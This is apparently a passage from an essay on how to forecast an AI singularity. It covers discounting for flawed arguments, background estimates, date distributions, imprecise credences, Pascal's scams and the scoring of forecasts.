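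Sempere also points out that many early arguments about AI risk imagined systems unlike modern ones, such as an idealised mathematical reasoner or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules. In 2023 he was unsure which of the old concerns, including self-improvement, still applied to deep learning. Researchers have since started to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, so the concept of self-improvement now has firmer support. The concepts of "superintelligence" and "human-level" AI have improved less, and a chain of argument from today's coding assistants to Chalmers's AI++ still depends on both.

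## How confident a forecaster should be

An argument can lead to a 95% probability of a singularity without justifying a credence of 95%. Its concepts may be too vague, its model may not fit the world, or its arithmetic may be wrong. The 95% applies only if the argument has no serious flaw, so the forecaster also has to estimate how likely a singularity is if the argument is flawed.

### Allowing for a faulty argument

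Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine the two cases in one formula:

P(A) = P(A given sound) × P(sound) + P(A given unsound) × P(unsound)

Here A is the event, and "sound" means that the argument about it has no serious flaw. Suppose that an argument makes a singularity 95% probable if it is sound, that it has a 60% chance of being sound, and that the forecaster would otherwise have put the probability at 10%. Then

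P(A) = 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.61

and the credence should be 61%.

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in very small risks. A safety study might conclude that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed, the probability becomes just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure. The assumed error rate may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

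When an argument is that reliable, the correction hardly changes a moderate probability such as 10%. But arguments about the singularity are much less reliable, so the correction can change any estimate they produce. To judge how likely a flaw is, Ord and colleagues recommend looking separately at the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation.

| Where the flaw is | An example from history | A possible example in singularity forecasts |
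|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody knew about radioactive heating | The economics of innovation may not hold for millions of AI researchers |
| Model | The designers of a 1954 nuclear test overlooked the effect of lithium-7 and got 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8 | Three subfields of AI may not represent AI research as a whole |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units | METR's curve-fitting mistake made its fitted curves too shallow |

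If the theory has a 70% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance of being adequate when the theory is, and the calculation has a 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 53% chance of being sound. These percentages are judgements too, but they are easier to discuss than a single number for the whole argument.

The correction is largest for Roodman's estimate of a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that world output never explodes. With a 5% chance that his model's structure is wrong, and an even chance of no explosion if it is, the estimate rises to 2.5%. However, a forecaster who has already chosen a likelihood ratio close to 1 because a measurement might be wrong shouldn't discount the result again for the same reason.

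### Why the background estimate matters so much

A flawed argument might be too cautious instead of too confident, but the two possibilities don't cancel out. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander explains why with an imagined election model that gives the incumbent a one in a billion chance of losing. If the program has a bug, the true chance could be one in a trillion, but someone who learns about the bug should go back to whatever they believed before seeing the model, which in his example is 50%.

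The correction therefore moves every credence towards the background estimate, the probability the forecaster would give without the argument. The next table assumes a 60% chance that the argument is sound.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Background of 1% | Background of 10% | Background of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 61% | 69% |
| 50% | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 12% |

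Believers end up less confident and sceptics less dismissive. The background estimate matters most to the sceptic. In the bottom row, raising it from 1% to 30% makes the final credence about 26 times as high, because the sceptical argument adds almost nothing to it. Even someone who is 90% sure that a proof of the impossibility of an intelligence explosion is sound should still give one a 1% chance if their background estimate is 10%.

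Alexander makes an exception for a fair lottery. If a billion people bought tickets, one in a billion is the background estimate of Bob's chance of winning, so it needs no correction. Even if the lottery is rigged, it is no more likely to be rigged for Bob than for anyone else. A very small credence in a singularity could go uncorrected only if it came from an equally good background estimate, and none of the proposed reference classes provides one.

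The kind of flaw can matter too. If a model of self-improving AI fails because it ignores a shortage of computing power for experiments, the probability of an explosion is lower than the background estimate. If it fails because it ignores each AI researcher becoming more intelligent, the probability is higher. A forecaster who doesn't know how an argument will fail can use the background estimate in either case.

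A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Suppose two arguments each imply a 95% probability and each have a 40% chance of being unsound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is only 16%, and the credence rises from 61% to 81%. If both depend on the same doubtful model, the credence stays at 61%.

### Dates, and the possibility of never

A forecast of when something will happen is a set of probabilities spread over many years, but people usually quote only the median. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of developing AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at a bit more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The next table compares his forecast with two invented ones and with Davidson's estimates for AGI, which ignore most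 of what people know about AI.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Invented: around mid-century | 1% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| Invented: soon or not at all | 45% | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| Davidson | 8% | 13% | 20% | 80% |

The first three have the same median, 2060, but their probabilities for 2036 range from 1% to 45%. Someone deciding whether to prepare in the next ten years needs those probabilities much more than the median. Davidson's forecast does not reach 50% this century, yet its 8% for 2036 is close to Karnofsky's 10%.

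A forecast should include a probability that the singularity never happens, because it may be impossible or people may stop it. If a forecaster in 2026 gives "never" a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% evenly over the next 80 years, the median date is 2076. If the forecaster leaves out "never" and spreads the full 100% evenly over the same 80 years, the median moves to 2066.

If the singularity has not arrived by 2066, the 40 percentage points originally assigned to the years before then are ruled out, as with the years that have passed in Vinge's window. That leaves 40 points for later years and 20 for never. The chance that it never arrives has risen from 20% to 33%, but the chance that it arrives in the next ten years has also risen, from 10% to 17%.

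A forecast of an intelligence explosion should usually cover a wider range of dates than a forecast of human-level AI, because it also includes uncertainty about what happens after human-level AI arrives. In the standard model of AI research, a thousandfold improvement in software could take anywhere from ten months to 47 years across plausible returns ratios. Adding a fixed two years to the date of human-level AI would hide that range.

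Weak methods can still rule out part of a forecast's range of dates. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends researcher Ajeya Cotra's method of estimating the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with biology. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method, but thinks it can help set bounds on the date. A forecaster could use it to decide that transformative AI is reasonably likely to arrive this century without believing the method's estimate of the particular year.

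### The case for always giving a number

Some people think a forecaster should put a probability on everything. *The Credence Assumption* quotes the writer Kaj Sotala, who holds that people who want correct beliefs must apply the laws of probability to them. Part of the support for this view comes from theorems about betting. If a person's choices don't fit any consistent set of probabilities, an opponent can offer them a "Dutch book", a combination of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

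The theorems require much less than this. Someone who gives a singularity a 1% chance is as safe from a Dutch book as someone who gives it 60%, provided they give 99% and 40%, respectively, to its not happening. As Karnofsky notes in *The Bayesian Mindset*, the theorems require only that people act as if they had probabilities. They don't require anyone to write the probabilities down.

A more serious objection is that a number can make ignorance look like knowledge. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses two satellites that may collide. If the tracking data are poor, each satellite could be almost anywhere in a large volume of space, so the calculated probability of a collision is small. Worse data can therefore make the satellites look safer. Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Someone with no idea when a singularity will happen might spread the probability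 evenly over a thousand years and get 1% for the next decade. An expert with good reasons to rule out an early singularity might also say 1%.

The best reply is that the number is only part of the forecast, and the forecaster can explain what it is based on. Sometimes there is also no better option. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the engineers who had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The paper argues that risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgement.

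### The case for a range

An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities used instead of a single number. A person with no idea and an expert might both put the chance of a singularity in the next decade at 1%, but if they could give a range, the first might say "0.1% to 30%" and the second "0.5% to 2%".

That difference can affect what people should do. David Chapman argued in a LessWrong discussion that two situations with the same probability can call for different decisions. For example, a funder should pay more for a study of AI progress if the current credence is a guess that the study could easily overturn. If the credence is already well supported, the study is less likely to change a decision.

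The philosopher Adam Elga objected that ranges can lead people to turn down free money. Suppose that someone's credence in a singularity by 2060 is 20% to 70%. They can take either or both of two bets:

- The first loses $10 if the singularity happens by then and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- The second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Together the bets are certain to make $5. But the first has a negative expected value at a probability of 70%, and the second does at 20%. Someone who accepts only bets that look good at every probability in the range could refuse both when offered them one at a time.

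Defenders of ranges can answer that this person should consider the bets together, which makes the sure profit obvious. They could also use the range to describe the evidence and choose one number inside it when they have to act. That seems the best practical compromise, though it means accepting that a range can't completely replace a number.

A forecaster's range must also exclude some probabilities, or the forecaster can't learn from evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves a range of 5% to 30% up to about 10% to 46%. A range of 0% to 100% doesn't move, because no likelihood ratio can change a credence of 0 or 1.

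### The case for giving no number

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. A roulette wheel involves risk. If the singularity involves what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, even a forecaster who gives only a range may be overconfident.

Yudkowsky comes close to this position in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, although he thinks the laws of probability apply to everything. He objects to people inventing a number, calculating with it, and then treating the result as their belief. "Numbers should come from numbers," he writes. People catch a ball better by watching it than by calculating a distribution of landing places, and they may likewise use a vague feeling of uncertainty better if they don't turn it into a percentage.

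Yudkowsky's example is an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, that he heard at a conference. The speaker gave a probability of at least one in a thousand that the safety papers were wrong, and at least one in a thousand that the machine would destroy the world if they were. Ord and colleagues use the same figures in their example of a flawed safety study. Yudkowsky did not object to saying that the papers might be wrong, but he thought the numbers made shaky reasoning look authoritative. He also thought no new physics paper could ever answer the argument, since that paper might be wrong too.

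Ord and colleagues argue that a new paper can reduce this doubt, though not remove it, if its argument doesn't depend on the earlier ones. One safety analysis of the collider argued first that any black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and the collider's black holes would then be harmless if stable ones made by cosmic rays were. If both claims were wrong, the long lives of certain stars would still show that black holes consume matter too slowly to threaten the Earth. Each step covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a safety study's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the probability of disaster to about one in ten million.

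The best objection to Yudkowsky's advice is that the people catching balls in his example have practised thousands of times and found out within seconds whether they were right, while nobody has practised forecasting singularities. There is therefore little reason to trust an untrained feeling about a singularity more than a rough calculation. Words such as "probably" also make a forecast harder to check afterwards, as with Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century.

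Yudkowsky admits that going without numbers left him inconsistent. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would have worried him much more than the collider. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as difficult as "the collider is safe" and be wrong only once. He preferred to leave the conflict unresolved rather than invent a number to remove it. His advice is convincing for probabilities this small, which nobody can check, but less so for a choice between 5% and 50%, where even crude reasons can show that one is closer to the truth and the difference could change a decision.

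### Who has the burden of proof

Sceptics often say that a claim as strange as the singularity needs very strong evidence, and Karnofsky tries to work out how strong. He suggests that the reaction "that's too wild" usually reflects a simple comparison that makes the claim look improbable. For example, when a founder says that a start-up will be the next Google, people compare it with the huge number of start-ups that never became anything like Google. The comparison gives an initial estimate of how likely the claim is, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to get from that estimate to the claim.

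Karnofsky claimed that this century has a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important one. If humanity has 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, a randomly chosen century has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. He argues that this century is special even without considering AI, because the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He also thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or an average of 1 in 1,000 per century. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 180 to 430, equivalent to seven to nine independent observations with a ratio of 2 each.

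The claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2100 needs much less evidence. A likelihood ratio of 8 is enough to raise Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds. Only three such observations would provide that. People who demand extraordinary evidence for "the singularity" should therefore say which claim they mean, since the amount required can differ by a factor of 50.

Karnofsky distrusts general rules against wild-sounding claims because some people presumably will live in the most important century, and such rules would lead them to deny it. This is a good objection to a rule that no realistic evidence could overcome, but not to starting with a low credence, because a rule that misleads people in one century out of a thousand is right in the other 999.

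Using the phrase "burden of proof" also confuses belief with action. Neither the believer nor the sceptic has a special burden in deciding what to believe, because both need a background estimate and have to change it when evidence arrives. A burden makes more sense when somebody wants to spend other people's money or restrict what they do.

### Pascal's scams

The computer scientist Nick Szabo thinks that enthusiasts for the singularity try to escape that burden. In an essay reposted in *Probability: Identifying Pascal Scams* (2013), he warns against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. The term "Pascal scam" refers to the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth betting on God. In the LessWrong discussion *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, the poster reports that Szabo confirmed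 he meant believers in the singularity, including Hanson. Szabo also wrote that a "quasi-plausible" catastrophic scenario doesn't oblige sceptics to disprove it or pay to prevent it.

His main point is that when the evidence is poor, nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance. If the prize is $1 billion, the first chance seems to be worth almost $1 million of effort, while the second is worth $1.

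That doesn't show that the chance is negligible. A forecaster who finds the two probabilities equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 2,000, which makes the chance worth $500,000. Szabo adds that new evidence is as likely to multiply a poorly supported probability by some factor as to divide it by that factor. Taken literally, this would make the original estimate too low. If a probability of 1 in 1,000 is equally likely to become 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, it should already be about 1 in 200. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right only if the tenfold fall is ten times as likely as the tenfold rise.

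Szabo's better argument is that human imagination and bias make the estimate more likely to fall. People notice and repeat frightening or exciting scenarios, so the ones that reach a forecaster have probably been selected for exaggeration. The forecaster should therefore lower the estimate now instead of waiting for new evidence.

The usual reply to Szabo is that the probabilities in question aren't tiny. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the institute Szabo seemed to be criticising had rejected Pascal's reasoning and called the risks quite probable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* says the same of the current debate about AI disasters. Another commenter objected that overstating the odds of a bad wager doesn't make it a good one. The reply therefore works only if the probability still isn't tiny after scrutiny, including the correction for faulty arguments.

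One commenter usefully proposed that reasoning is Pascalian when someone's model implies that an event is impossible and their only reason to give it any probability is that the model may be wrong. This describes the sceptic with a 90% reliable proof and a final credence of 1%, but not someone who has found some evidence for an explosion, even if their credence is also 1%.

Ord and colleagues would still take the sceptic's 1% seriously. They deny that their method would forbid every action, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. An intelligence explosion is more like the collider than the pencil, because it has a proposed mechanism that researchers can investigate.

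Even if an intelligence explosion is likely, spending money on it is justified only if the spending could make a difference. If an explosion has a 10% chance of happening and a donation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing how it turns out, the donation has a 1 in a million chance of making a difference. Commenters disagreed about how likely a donation to the institute was to change the outcome.

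According to *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, Karnofsky once suggested a different defence against Pascal's reasoning, in which experience gives people a rough distribution for how much good their actions do, such as a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that curve, the probability of an action doing at least 10 units of good is about 1 in 10²³, which is too low for ordinary promises of enormous benefits to outweigh. The essay objects that this reasoning would make people far too sceptical of rare, extreme events. A farmer in 1700 who applied it to past growth could have dismissed the Industrial Revolution as practically impossible.

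### How to write down a forecast

A forecaster should specify a version of the singularity and a date. Sempere warns that AI might meet a definition of AGI precise enough to forecast and still not change the world much, so a probability of "AGI by 2036" isn't the probability of a singularity. A clearer forecast, with invented numbers, might be a 15% chance that in some calendar year before 2036, AI software will improve at least ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The forecaster could put the chance of this happening before 2060 at 35% and before 2100 at 45%, which leaves 55% for later or never.

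The forecaster should also state the background estimate. If it was 5%, readers can work out that the evidence had a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.4. A reader who accepts the evidence but prefers a background estimate of 1% can then calculate a result of about 3%. If the forecaster leaves the background estimate out, the two might argue about the evidence when they really disagree about that estimate.

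*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separating two credences: the one a forecaster would hold based only on their own reading of the evidence (say, 80%) and the one they hold after allowing for other people's opinions (say, 60%). The first is usually more useful to publish, because if everyone published the second, anyone who combined the forecasts would count the shared opinions several times.

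A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the forecast. Suppose the forecaster expects outside evaluators to examine a leading AI company in 2028. If the explosion is coming, the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance they will find the company's research going at least four times as fast as in early 2025, and if it isn't, a 25% chance. Finding this would raise the 15% credence to 35%, and not finding it would lower it to about 6%. The forecaster should also name the evaluators and the measurement, because the estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

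The forecaster's numbers imply a 32.5% chance of seeing the speed-up. The average of 35% and 6%, weighted by the chance of each, is then 15%, which matches the original credence, as it should. If the average were higher, the forecaster would expect to become more confident and should raise the credence now.

Other people can score the 32.5% prediction in 2028. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a rival had said 10% and the evaluators found the speed-up, the result would favour the forecaster by 3.25 to 1. If they didn't find it, the result would favour the rival by 1.3 to 1. Scores from many such questions can be added together.

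In *I've got to admit I disagree with a lot of Advancing Certainty*, a commenter proposed this kind of scoring to settle a dispute about whether people can justify very high confidence. The commenter suggested questions such as whether Canada is larger than the Mediterranean Sea, and admitted that the test would need quite a lot of them. General-knowledge questions can reveal overconfidence but not who understands AI. Questions about next year's benchmark scores may not reveal that either, since people who expected human-level AI early and those who expected it late did about equally well on them in 2025. The most informative questions are those the two groups answer differently, such as whether AI systems will be choosing which experiments to run by 2028.
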